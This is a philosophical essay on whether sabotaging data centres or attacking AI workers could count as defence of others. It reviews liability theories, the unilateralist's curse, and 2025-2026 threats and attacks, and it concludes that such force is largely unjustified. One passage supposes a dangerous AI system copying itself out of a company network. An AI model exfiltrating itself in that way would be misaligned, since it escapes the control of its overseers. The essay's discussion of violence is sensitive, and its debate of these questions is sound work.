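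Anthropic could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger, since Evan Hubinger, one of its research leaders, has publicly warned of it. Such a company would probably say that its work makes everyone safer because a less careful rival would take its place if it stopped. If that is correct, the company may have a lesser-evil justification, and McMahan and others think people with such a justification aren't liable. A saboteur who thinks the company is wrong has to estimate what its rivals would do without it, and she needs the same estimate to show that damaging its property would help.

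Many other people have a stake in the equipment. One firm may own a data centre, another may own the chips inside it, and dozens of customers may rent those chips. Contributing only a little to a harm doesn't always excuse someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case in which 110 helpers each pour a litre of water into a bath so that a murderer can drown someone, and suggests that the victim may kill one of them if that is his only way to escape. But those helpers took money to help with a murder, while a hospital that keeps its records in a data centre hasn't agreed to help harm anyone, so damaging those records needs a lesser-evil justification.

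A recent attack in Montreal shows how much a real case can differ from the philosophers' examples. In September 2026 vandals smashed the windows of a building that belongs to Mila, Quebec's AI institute, covered its walls with anti-AI graffiti, and damaged a nearby AI company's building (Wilkins 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). The police thought about ten people had taken part. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of AI. Even if the institute were liable, its windows were not a weapon, and breaking them did not protect anyone. Manson makes the same criticism of the climate activists who threw soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*.

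### The five conditions applied to AI

People who fear extinction can easily satisfy Manson's rule about values, because everybody accepts that killing is wrong. But he designed the rule for disagreements about morality, and people who disagree about AI mostly disagree about what will happen. A saboteur whose forecast is wrong forces it on everyone else, even though they share her values. Not every opponent of AI could claim to be defending others. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) found that online threats to sabotage data centres had multiplied over the previous year, and that opposition to AI had ethical, environmental, economic and religious motives. Someone who attacks a data centre because he has lost his job isn't defending anybody's life, even though he has a grievance.

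Even if the danger is real, sabotage would need a reasonable chance of reducing it, and the same company or its rivals can easily replace lost AI work. If a whole country falls behind, laboratories elsewhere can catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, opposes unlawful violence against the industry. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues that researchers would leave for other companies. One reader answered that having the researchers in fewer companies would still be good. That might be true if the remaining companies were easier to regulate, but it would also matter which companies remained.

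A saboteur might hope only for a delay that safety researchers or governments could use. But a delay could also do harm if the most careful company lost its lead, or if governments moved the work into secret military programmes that outsiders could not check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states halt this kind of development together. It concludes that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, whereas Reznicek and Montoya's sabotage delayed one pipeline by two months.

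Sabotage by states could work differently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how countries could keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The threat alone might be enough, because every government would expect retaliation if it raced ahead. But the arrangement is stable only while governments can see and disrupt one another's work, and it is hard to predict whether they will be able to. Private saboteurs don't have that reach, so they would mostly slow down nearby companies, which might help foreign competitors.

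Proportionality is difficult because the strict test applies to bystanders, who include hospitals and other innocent users of a data centre. The saboteur also claims to be defending people who may not want her help. Some philosophers think that nobody may defend a person who validly refuses. On one version of this view, a defender who puts bystanders at risk may not count the benefit to people who refuse. If closing the chemical plant would avert 20 deaths, but half of the people saved had refused the saboteur's help, she could count only 10 averted deaths against the 30 she adds. Many of the people an AI saboteur says she is saving would refuse because they don't believe in the danger or are waiting for a cure.

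Lawful routes also remain open, which makes necessity hard to show. Members of Congress have proposed a ban on superintelligence. In Finland, reports that builders had felled 400,000 trees for Google data centres led to a halt in work and to environmental reviews (Walsh, 2026, *Google data centers face backlash over Finland forest clearances*). Wilkins reports that by mid-August 2026 opposition threatened some $130 billion of investment in American data centres. These routes are under strain. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes arrests of residents at public meetings and threats against local officials. Companies can also respond to a lawful refusal by building elsewhere. But people who stop a data centre at a planning meeting haven't endangered anyone, so they need much less evidence than saboteurs do that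 stopping it will help. Legislators, unlike saboteurs, can also bind every company in a country at once.

Discrimination is one of the hardest conditions to be sure of meeting, although it is the easiest to state. A saboteur who aims only at machines can still hurt a technician inside the building or a patient whose hospital loses its computers.

### Why a vast stake doesn't settle it

One answer to all these doubts is based on the number of lives at stake. About eight billion people are alive, so an act that lowered the chance of human extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would avert 80,000 expected deaths. On this argument, wrecked servers and even a few deaths seem to matter very little by comparison.

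This reasoning works when the harm done by the sabotage stays the same as the number of people at risk grows. If the disaster at the chemical plant threatened 10 million people instead of 10,000, closing the plant would avert 20,000 expected deaths, far more than the 30 expected from the damage. The reasoning fails when the act might make the disaster itself more likely, because that harm grows with the number of people at risk. Even without the accident, if the replacement plant had a 2.5% chance of disaster instead of 2%, and a 90% chance of being built, closing the first plant would raise the overall risk from 2% to 2.25%. That would add 25 expected deaths if 10,000 people were at risk, and 25,000 if 10 million were.

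Sabotage against AI may be a mistake of this kind. If an attack is as likely to raise the chance of extinction as to lower it, and by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero however many lives are at stake.

A defender could object that nobody's evidence is so perfectly balanced. Suppose she thinks an attack has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, which would save 80,000 lives in expectation, and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit is 60% of 80,000 minus 40% of 80,000, or 16,000 lives saved. But if a failure would do twice as much harm as a success would do good, she has to subtract 40% of 160,000 instead, and the expected result is 16,000 lives lost. The result therefore depends on her estimate of how rivals, governments and the public would respond, and there are no past AI takeovers or successful campaigns against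 one to learn from.

Secrecy makes it harder to justify sabotage by its results. Turner argues that a saboteur who wants to do so has to find out how much damage would change the owner's mind, what good that would do, and whether the owner might react with anger instead of caution. Asking the people who know would probably give her away. He concludes that saboteurs who don't want to get caught would be wise to skip the research that could justify their actions. They could rely on published work instead, which might be enough for a local gravel pit, but researchers disagree in published work on AI about whether a delay would help.

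Lawful campaigners face the same uncertainty, since a badly designed pause could also backfire. But they don't have to justify destroying anyone's property or endangering a patient, and voters can reverse their policy if later evidence counts against it.

Anyone justifying sabotage against AI as defence of others would have to show that a particular system seriously threatens people's lives, and that damaging particular property would lower the total danger once everyone had reacted. They would also have to show that the owner is liable, and that the benefit far outweighs the harm to people who aren't liable. Finally, they would need evidence that lawful methods were less likely to work in the time available.

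An employee who is alone at night and sees a dangerous system copying itself out of the company's network could justify cutting the power as defence of others. The threat is specific and immediate, and no competitor can replace that system within the hour. But her employer would almost certainly want her to do it. An outsider who attacks a data centre because AI in general is dangerous doesn't know that the machines inside threaten anyone, or that stopping them would make anyone safer.

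## Acting on one's own judgement of a disputed danger

The protester in the lobby and the saboteur at the data centre both act on a belief about the danger of AI in general that many well-informed people reject. The protester and the saboteur may be right, but they have to decide what to do while the disagreement lasts, as do people who are just as sure of other dangers.

### How far informed people disagree

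Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In late 2023 they got answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. They asked some respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, the same as in 2022. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. They asked other respondents only about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The higher figure is odd, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, and it suggests that many of the answers were rough impressions.

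Professional forecasters are less worried about AI than AI experts are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events, and 80 experts on threats to humanity. They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another, but this hardly narrowed the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. The superforecasters' median estimate that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%. For a disaster in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

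Neither group has earned much deference. The same superforecasters badly underestimated how well AI would do at the mathematical olympiad, and publishing papers about AI doesn't make anyone good at predicting its effects. Both groups' answers also predate the systems that worried Paul Christiano in 2026, so their answers might be different now.

Still, even 0.38% of eight billion people is about 30 million expected deaths, and no regulator would accept that from a chemical plant. The sceptical forecasters' figure is therefore a good argument for controlling AI, but a much weaker one for breaking the law, because nobody asked any of the forecasters whether blocking a door or wrecking a server would reduce the risk.

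### Is it arrogant to disobey?

Daniel Weinstock, who calls much civil disobedience self-indulgent, also objects that it implies the protester knows best. As Brownlee reports his argument, serious political parties have good grounds for thinking they know more than an individual protester, because they commission studies, consult widely and defend their policies in inquiries and election debates. Following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, he adds that the main reason to defer to them is that people who will go on disagreeing still need a common policy, and a vote takes account of everyone's view without requiring anyone to change it. On this argument, someone who disobeys gives her own view a higher status than her neighbours'.

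The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the charge of "epistemic arrogance" and refers readers to a response by the philosopher Tine Hindkjær Madsen. Her doctoral thesis, *On Civil Disobedience and Liberal Democracy* (2019), asks separately whether dissenters are arrogant and whether superior political knowledge can defeat the majority's authority. Separating these questions makes the charge much weaker. A researcher who has read her opponents carefully and still thinks Congress is wrong about AI isn't arrogant, any more than someone who votes for the losing side is. But knowing more than Congress wouldn't by itself entitle her to decide for everybody, just as a doctor's knowledge doesn't entitle him to operate on a patient who refuses.

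Brownlee denies that legislators usually know best. She endorses the philosopher C. A. J. Coady's point that investigative journalists or former diplomats may understand an issue better than the government does, and that moral insight is no more likely to be found in a legislature than elsewhere. The claim about understanding is plausible for AI, since a company's engineers see test results that senators don't. But it doesn't help a protester much, because experts such as Yann LeCun and Christiano disagree about the danger, and a protester who defers to expertise still has to choose between them.

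Her other, better answer is that civil disobedients restrain themselves partly because they realise they might be mistaken, and that they stay to hear what others say. Protesters in a lobby can truthfully claim this. A saboteur may privately have the same doubts, but she imposes the result before anyone can reply.

### A duty to check

Bryan (2023) argues in *The Epistemic Dimensions of Civil Disobedience* that disobedience requires more than sincerity and restraint, because it imposes burdens on people who never agreed to them. When the climate group Insulate Britain blocked roads in autumn 2021, for instance, policing the protests cost over £4 million. Bryan therefore thinks dissenters owe it to their fellow citizens to take reasonable steps to make sure they aren't mistaken. They should check their factual claims against reliable sources, talk to people with other views, and on technical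 subjects find respected experts without ignoring those in the field who disagree. In a group, some members can do this for the rest.

Bryan's test case is the protests against Covid restrictions, some of whose participants believed the pandemic was a hoax. On Brownlee's account, a belief that falls below a minimum standard of evidence doesn't count as a conviction, so the participants who believed this would not be committing civil disobedience. Bryan finds that strange. He would say they were committing civil disobedience and wronging others by not checking their belief first.

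The duty to check is stronger when an act would harm or burden others more. It is weaker under oppression, and may disappear where a government controls the news. Urgency also weakens it but doesn't cancel it. Bryan excuses Edward Snowden for not discussing his plans widely, because he would have been caught. He doesn't think a deadline excuses climate activists from checking, because they have had plenty of time to read the science. Most people protesting against AI also have time to check, since they can find LeCun's arguments in an afternoon.

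Bryan defends this duty only for civil disobedience, but it would be surprising if people who destroy property were allowed to check the evidence less carefully than people who sit down in a road. The duty disqualifies someone who never looked at the evidence, but it can't settle the dispute over AI, because two people who have both looked carefully may still disagree.

### The unilateralist's curse

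In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia, remarking that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have imported rabbits, and it didn't matter how many of them had decided against it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, whether it is taken depends on the person who is most optimistic about it, so a large enough group can cause trouble even if every member is careful.

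Suppose that some drastic act against AI would in fact do more harm than good, and that each of *N* groups has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it justified. Each group then refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If their errors are independent, they all refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each group independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 41% for five groups and 88% for twenty. To keep that chance to 10% with twenty groups, each group would have to be wrong only about 0.5% of the time.

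Nobody in this model is selfish or biased towards action. A well-known result about juries says that the average judgement of many fairly reliable people tends to be right, but the model gives the reverse result because the most extreme judgement decides whether the act happens. When the act is a good idea, having many groups does no harm, since one of them will almost certainly do it.

The figures of 41% and 88% depend heavily on the groups' errors being independent, which is doubtful for groups that read the same books and follow the same researchers. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance that at least one acts would stay at 10% however many groups there were. Suppose instead there is a 5% chance that one persuasive but mistaken report convinces all twenty, and that their other errors are independent, with each group still wrong 10% of the time overall. The chance that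 at least one acts is then 68% rather than 88%, but on average two of the twenty groups still go wrong, and when the report misleads them, all twenty act at once. Shared reading also means that the groups' agreement with each other is weak evidence that they are right.

AI protesters can apply this argument to the companies. If several companies could build a dangerous system, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead, much as one country might start cooling the planet after nineteen others had decided against it. This seems right to me, and it is a strong reason to have common rules for the companies. But the problem still applies to the protesters, because Bostrom and colleagues find the same bias when any member of a group can spoil a project, and they warn that people who disagree could waste effort working against each other.

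### Three remedies, and Ellsberg

Bostrom and colleagues ask people in this situation to become less willing to act alone, and suggest three ways of going about it.

They can share their information and arguments before anyone acts. This sometimes brings agreement, but the forecasting tournament shows that months of discussion may achieve little, and people planning a crime can't discuss it widely.

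They can also correct their own estimates, as experienced bidders do at auctions. A bidder who wins has probably overestimated what the item is worth, so she should bid less than her first guess. Similarly, a group should estimate an act's value on the assumption that everyone else who considered it decided against it. In the paper's example, where errors are typically about one unit, a person who alone faces the choice should act if she estimates any benefit. If four people face it, each should act only if she estimates a benefit of at least about one unit. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people often treat the curse as a flaw inherent in all agents. Those who make this correction can largely avoid the curse, but they need some idea of how many others have faced the same choice.

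Finally, people can keep their opinion and let others decide, a policy the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They can follow existing laws, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA until scientists could agree on safety rules, which they did at the Asilomar conference the next year. But deferring to the law has two exceptions that are serious for people protesting against AI. It works badly if the law is biased, or if each country decides for itself, since the most optimistic country will then go first.

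Daniel Ellsberg is the obvious counterexample. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may well have done more good than harm in the past, a concession on which *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case. But they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a push towards independence did them good. They also suggest widening the imaginary vote to include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to see the Pentagon Papers.

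The last suggestion works for Ellsberg, because his leak gave the public something to judge. It helps a saboteur less. If she imagines a vote among everyone AI might kill, she has no particular reason to expect a majority to support wrecking data centres. If she does expect one, she has a good reason to campaign for a law.

### Who else the rule would cover

Someone who defends force against AI by saying that AI threatens millions of lives is implicitly appealing to a rule. If the rule is that people may use force when they are sincerely convinced of mass harm, it also covers people who believe that abortion kills millions of children, that vaccines are poisoning the population, or that genetically modified crops will. Some of them are at least as sincere as anyone who fears AI. Hardly anyone who accepts force against AI would accept it in all of these cases, so sincerity can't be what justifies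 force.

Madsen (2019), in *On a Belief-relative Moral Right to Civil Disobedience*, makes a related argument against Brownlee's view that people have a right to disobey whatever their cause. She argues that any permission to disobey must respect the value that supports it. If it rests on people's autonomy, for example, it can't extend to acts that violate other people's autonomy. That would rule out much use of force, even by protesters who turn out to be right.

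A test of this kind can be misused. In a conference paper, Pineda (2013) describes how the majority on a US commission likened civil rights leaders who disobeyed court injunctions to segregationist governors who defied the courts. Both groups broke the law on principle, but the comparison is absurd because the civil rights leaders were resisting an injustice that the governors were committing.

A defender of force can reply that the rule should require the belief to be true. Under that rule, people may use force against a real mass threat, but opponents of vaccines may not, because they are wrong about the threat. This may be a correct account of which acts are justified, but it is useless as advice, since opponents of vaccines also think their belief is true and will read the rule as permission.

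Requiring a *well-supported* belief is more promising. The usual objection is that people can't tell whether they meet this condition either, since a man who has spent five years on vaccine websites feels thoroughly informed. I think this is partly right. People are bad at judging how good their evidence is, but they can tell whether they have asked a qualified critic to look for mistakes in it, and outsiders can check this too. An opponent of vaccines who does this will find that large studies and nearly every medical body contradict him. Abortion is different because the two sides mainly disagree about the moral status of the foetus, which no study will settle.

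AI is an intermediate case. Fear of it easily meets a minimum standard of evidence, but the surveys don't show that the danger is large or close enough to justify sabotage. The rule permits action for a great many causes if "well-supported" means only that some qualified people agree, but if most must agree, it excludes drastic action against AI, at least for now.

### Why irreversible and covert acts need more certainty

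Suppose an act would do as much good if its author is right as it would do harm if she is wrong. If nobody can undo the harm, she should be more than 50% sure before she acts. If other people could notice the mistake and stop it after a tenth of the harm, it would be enough for her to be about 9% sure. Milder acts usually do less good as well, but even if hers did only a fifth as much good, she would need to be just over 33% sure. Now suppose she thinks she is 60% sure, when a fair reading of the evidence would make her 40% sure. The irreversible act is then a mistake and the correctable one is still worthwhile. (This leaves aside proportionality, which would demand still more certainty before she endangers bystanders.)

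The police can end a mistaken sit-in within hours. Wrecked equipment takes longer to replace, and if a technician in the building is killed, the death can't be undone. Bostrom and colleagues likewise say that the unilateralist's curse is worse when the action is irreversible, as it was in the rabbit case.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. A covert group may never learn that ten other groups considered the same plan and dropped it. After it acts, nobody can question its members or stop them from acting again. If an open protester has misread the evidence, the prosecutor, the newspapers and probably her own movement will point it out. Anonymous leaks are a partial exception, because other researchers can check the documents.

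The protester's best reply is that extinction is also irreversible, so waiting may be a mistake that nobody can correct. This is a good reason to act before the danger is certain, and it justifies a lot of lobbying, marches and sit-ins even if the probability of extinction is fairly low. An irreversible act would still have to be a last resort and likely to help. Someone who is unsure how dangerous AI is will usually be even less sure that sabotage would make it safer.

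## Violence against persons

Malm, Manson and Delmas would all allow some damage to property, but they rule out violence against people or allow it only rarely.

They have good reasons to be stricter about people than about things. As Malm says, a car has no rights. A saboteur can also pay the owner for a wrecked car, but nobody can compensate a person who has been killed. And if the danger turns out to be imaginary, killing is a worse mistake than wasting equipment, because it takes the life of someone who threatened nobody.

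Still, hardly anyone thinks that hurting people is always wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, apart from strict pacifists, moralists and legal systems agree that a victim may kill a culpable would-be murderer if that is the only way to survive. John Morreall gives a similar example of defending someone else, in which a bystander attacks a slave owner so that a runaway can escape. An argument for violence against people who build AI would have to show that they resemble the would-be murderer or the slave owner.

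### What makes a person liable to defensive harm

Philosophers agree that the murderer has lost his right not to be harmed, but they disagree about why.

Kimberly Ferzan defends the culpability account, on which someone who threatens other people is liable only if she is to blame for the threat. The murderer is therefore liable, but McMahan's careful driver, who loses control of her car, is not. So the pedestrian in her path could not appeal to liability to justify killing her to save himself, which many people find too strict.

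Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account is far more permissive. In a case of Robert Nozick's, the wind blows a woman down a well where a man is trapped, and she will crush him unless he vaporises her with a ray gun. Thomson thinks he may do so, because the woman will violate his right not to be killed if she lands on him, even though she hasn't done anything. Critics reply that a falling stone would then violate his rights too. They add that if a man who maliciously blocks a fire escape is liable, Thomson seems committed to saying that someone who blocks it innocently is also liable, although she denies that they are.

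The responsibility account falls between these two. Michael Otsuka holds that people are morally responsible for a threat if they are of sound mind, in control of their actions and aware that those actions are dangerous. The falling woman controls nothing, so she keeps her rights. The driver meets all of these conditions, and McMahan thinks it is fairer for her to suffer the harm than for the pedestrian to, because she chose to take the risk. But he also says that a man whose phone has been secretly rigged by a terrorist is not liable if his call sets off a bomb. The driver and the caller seem to differ only in how likely each was to kill somebody, and both chances were tiny. Seth Lazar objects that taking an ordinary risk and having very bad luck is not enough to make anyone lose the right to live.

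Jonathan Quong looks instead at whether a person treats others as if they lacked rights. A homeowner who mistakes a harmless stranger for an escaped murderer and aims a shotgun at him treats him as someone she may kill. The careful driver doesn't treat the pedestrian that way, because the practice of prudent driving benefits people generally and nobody has a right that others refrain from it.

If an AI system really were about to kill people, the causal account might make its engineers liable even if nobody could have foreseen the disaster. On the other accounts, their liability would depend on what they knew or whether they were to blame. The looser accounts make it easier to argue that engineers are liable, but even these were designed for cases much simpler than a research laboratory.

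### Obstacles to holding AI workers liable

A murderer attacking his victim is an imminent threat. Criminal law usually allows lethal self-defence only against such threats, and many philosophers treat that rule as a rough test of whether force is necessary. But suppose a kidnapper tells his prisoner that he will kill her next week, and her only chance to escape is to hurt him today. She surely needn't wait, so a more distant danger can justify force in principle. The kidnapper, however, has already decided to kill a particular person who cannot call for help. An AI engineer writing code doesn't intend to kill anybody, and her work could lead to a catastrophe only after many more decisions, including her own decision to carry on.

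Her contribution is also small, since thousands of people write the software, design the chips and provide the money. Helpers are not always protected by their distance from the final act. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a woman makes arrows, another woman dips them in poison, and a man shoots them at a victim, who can save herself only by shooting one of the women. Most people think the victim may do so. But those women knowingly supply an archer, whereas most people in the AI industry are more like civilians whose taxes and labour support an unjust war. McMahan and Cécile Fabre have both argued that such contributions are too slight to make civilians liable to be killed.

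The case of the 110 helpers who fill the murderer's bath counts against that argument. But the victim in the bath survives by killing one helper, whereas killing an AI engineer saves nobody because her employer will hire someone else.

Saba Bazargan offers another way to hold minor participants liable. He imagines a lookout who falls asleep during a bank robbery, and so contributes nothing when the gang threatens to kill a witness. A passer-by can save the witness only by shooting the lookout, and Bazargan thinks the lookout is liable because he joined the robbery intending to do his part. An opponent of AI could say that everyone who works for an AI company has joined a reckless project in the same way. But everyone, including the lookout, can see that robbing a bank is wrong, whereas the opponent and the engineer disagree about whether building AI is wrong.

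The uncertainty of the danger makes these problems much worse. Suppose someone accepts the most pessimistic forecast mentioned so far, Paul Christiano's 50%, and thinks that each of five companies is equally likely to cause the disaster. Each company then has a 10% chance of causing it. If she attacked an employee of one of them, there would be a 90% chance that his company would not have caused the disaster. With the 5% estimate that AI researchers typically give, that chance would be 99%.

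Some philosophers think people can be liable to defensive harm merely for seeming dangerous. If a prankster points a realistic toy gun at a stranger and shouts that it is time to die, they say, a defender who shoots him does him no wrong. This argument does not extend to AI executives who have said that the technology might kill everyone. The prankster means to deceive and leaves people only a second or two to react, while an executive who gives an honest warning leaves them plenty of time to check it. Companies would also stop giving honest warnings if people lost their right to life by doing so.

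Many people at these companies sincerely believe that their work makes a catastrophe less likely. On the culpability account, a safety researcher who reasonably believes this isn't liable, even if she is wrong. She seems not to be liable on Quong's account either. David Clark objects that Quong's account exempts anyone who mistakenly thinks she is imposing a risk as the lesser evil, since she doesn't deny that other people have rights. The researcher has less protection under McMahan's account, because she knows the work is dangerous and has chosen to do it. Under all three accounts, an engineer who privately thought the work was reckless and stayed for the money would have less protection than the researcher, but an attacker can't tell from outside which of the two someone is.

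Attacking someone at home or at an office can also endanger bystanders, such as family members, neighbours, guards and cleaners. None of them is liable to attack on any plausible account, so an attacker who endangered them would need a lesser-evil justification.

Suppose that, despite all this, some executive is culpable. Some philosophers believe that liability depends only on what a person has done. On their view, someone who has fatally poisoned a victim is liable to be killed even if killing her can no longer save the victim, so an attack on the executive might not wrong him. But they still think it is wrong, all things considered, to kill someone to no purpose. McMahan thinks nobody is liable to harm that achieves nothing, and Helen Frowe thinks people are liable only to harm that is a means of averting the threat. On either view, a pointless attack also wrongs the executive, however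 badly he has behaved.

### Brennan on force against officials

The philosopher Jason Brennan has gone further than most in defending force against people the law protects. In *When All Else Fails* (2018), he argues that government agents have no special immunity from defensive force, so people may deceive, obstruct or attack an official whenever they could do the same to a private person behaving the same way. If a bystander may use force to stop a mugger from beating a helpless man to death, she may use it to stop a police officer from doing so. Brennan extends the principle to lawmakers and presidents, and thinks it holds in democracies too.

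Brennan's argument is hard to answer because it starts from something most people already accept, that a bystander may stop a mugger. They then have to explain why it should matter if the attacker is a police officer. A general duty to obey the law doesn't seem to explain it, because few people think such a duty requires anyone to watch a man being beaten to death. The main worry is that bystanders will misjudge what they see. An arrest can look like an assault, and courts exist partly to correct officers who go too far. Brennan can reply that people also misjudge fights between civilians, and that they should take the same care in both cases. That reply is persuasive when the injustice is happening in front of someone, but less so when she would have to judge a policy whose effects are years away.

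Brennan's principle helps an opponent of AI answer the point that AI development is legal, since on his view legal permission doesn't shield someone who is about to kill an innocent person. But the principle only removes an immunity, and AI engineers are private citizens who never had one. The ordinary rules of defence already apply to them, and Brennan keeps those rules largely intact. The defender must reasonably believe that somebody is about to inflict a serious and unjust harm, and that force is necessary to prevent it. The bystander can see the beating, and when the officer stops, the man on the ground is safe. Someone who attacks an AI executive can't point to anything comparable. She could hope to reduce the danger only by frightening other people into changing their behaviour, and the right Brennan defends, to stop an injustice, doesn't extend to making policy by intimidation.

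### The threats and attacks of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over threats that the authorities attributed to Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI. The group, which had always had a non-violence policy, said it had expelled him and disavowed his conduct. When Kirchner disappeared, a safety advocate who campaigns for limits on AI phoned AI companies' security teams to warn them.

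In April 2026 somebody fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported data centre development. The motive was unclear in early accounts, and people oppose data centres for many reasons unrelated to extinction.

That same month, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company. Prosecutors allege that on 10 April he threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt. The federal charges concern explosives and an unregistered firearm. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* lists eight state charges, including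 two counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, and a judge later ordered him held until trial.

PBS's *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home was in midst* (2026) reports that at his first appearance in state court, his lawyers said he had been having a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had overcharged him. By July his public defender was describing acute psychosis, though she was not then asking the court to divert him into treatment. On 8 July, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

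Reporters described an incident two days after the fire as a second attack on Altman's home. Police arrested two people for negligently firing a gun, and OpenAI said that the incident was unrelated to Altman and that nothing suggested anyone had targeted his house.

PauseAI condemned the firebombing unequivocally. The suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server but had no role in the organisation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports this in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, found no explicit call for violence in the messages. He accepts that PauseAI sincerely opposes violence, but thinks it should be more careful about its rhetoric. He also calls a statement by Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI "quite bad".

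It is hard to draw conclusions about the wider movement from these events. The firebombing is poor evidence of what fear of AI leads people to do if the defence is right about the defendant's psychosis. It is better evidence if the prosecution is right that he spent weeks preparing, though it still concerns only one man.

### Does belief in extinction imply violence?

After the fire, some supporters of rapid AI development argued that the people warning about extinction were either dangerous or insincere. They reasoned that it is obviously right to use force to stop a man who is about to set off a bomb that would kill a whole city, and that people who think AI companies will probably kill everyone should feel the same way about those who run them. Mowshowitz quotes one critic who wrote that it "is not coherent" to expect AI leaders to cause extinction and yet rule out force against them.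 Others called the people giving the warnings cowards who didn't believe their own words.

Most people do accept force against the bomber, so this challenge needs an answer. But the bomber the critics describe resembles the murderer in every relevant respect, because he is about to act, he means to kill, and stopping him saves the city. The critics haven't shown that AI executives are like him. A person can believe that an industry will probably cause a catastrophe without believing that any one of its members is about to commit a murder that violence would prevent.

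By the critics' principle, their own allies who expect AI to cure deadly diseases would also have to attack the people campaigning for a pause. Mowshowitz reports that a few enthusiasts have made threats on these grounds. Most have not, and nobody concludes from this that they don't really expect the cures.

**The strategic reply.** Eliezer Yudkowsky's main answer is that violence wouldn't work. He argues that a ban has to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly as one built in California. If one researcher stops, someone else finds the missing piece a few months later. Stopping 5% of AI research therefore wouldn't save 5% of humanity, whereas closing one coal plant does a little good by itself. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, says that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Yudkowsky gives the example of a father whose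 child has cancer, who might be willing to do anything, but killing puppies won't cure her.

The advocate who warned the companies about Kirchner expects violence to help opponents discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. The advocate also expects it to push governments to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international agreements harder.

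The puppies are not a perfect comparison, as one of Yudkowsky's readers objected, because a puppy has no connection with cancer, whereas an AI executive has some influence on AI. An attacker might reason that removing him would buy time, or that fear would drive others out of the field. Yudkowsky's own argument allows for a few months' delay, and supporters of a pause think extra time is valuable. So he can't show that violence would have no useful effect. He can say that any such effect would be small and uncertain, and would probably be outweighed by the damage to the coalition that a treaty needs. That reply is convincing as things stand, but it depends on researchers being replaceable and on the public reacting badly, and critics ask what he would say if neither were true.

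Mowshowitz writes that violence would be immoral even if it were effective. He says people stress that it doesn't work because that is less obvious than its immorality, and he finds it absurd to treat their silence about morality as an admission that they would support violence if it worked. When someone says that robbing a bank is a poor way to pay off a mortgage, nobody concludes that he would do it if the odds were better.

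Yudkowsky also has a moral reply, which he first gave in 2008. He thinks human beings evolved to find persuasive reasons for grabbing power and hurting their rivals, and to feel sincere while doing it. When someone's reasoning tells her that she must do something terrible for the greater good, she should suspect the reasoning, since it goes wrong far more often than it seems to the person doing it. People therefore do better to follow a rule against such acts even when breaking it looks justified. This is a good reply because it still applies when the attacker is certain of success. It is weaker if taken to cover every case, since a bystander who stops a fatal beating also acts on her own reasoning, and differs from the attacker mostly in how little reasoning she needs.

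Mowshowitz goes further, saying that political violence is never acceptable. Several of his readers objected that many states began in rebellion and that corrupt regimes sometimes leave people no alternative. They have a point, since anyone who thinks armed resistance to the Nazis was right cannot accept his rule as worded. He also makes an exception himself, for a state enforcing its laws. The rule works much better when it is limited to people who live under a functioning government and disagree with their neighbours about what a technology will do.

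If an attack wouldn't save anyone, that is part of the moral case against it. On every standard account of self-defence, force that harms people must serve some purpose, and force that harms bystanders must do a great deal of good. The theory therefore doesn't support the critics' division of these replies into moral and merely tactical ones. Someone who objects that an attack wouldn't save anyone needn't be hiding a wish to attack people.

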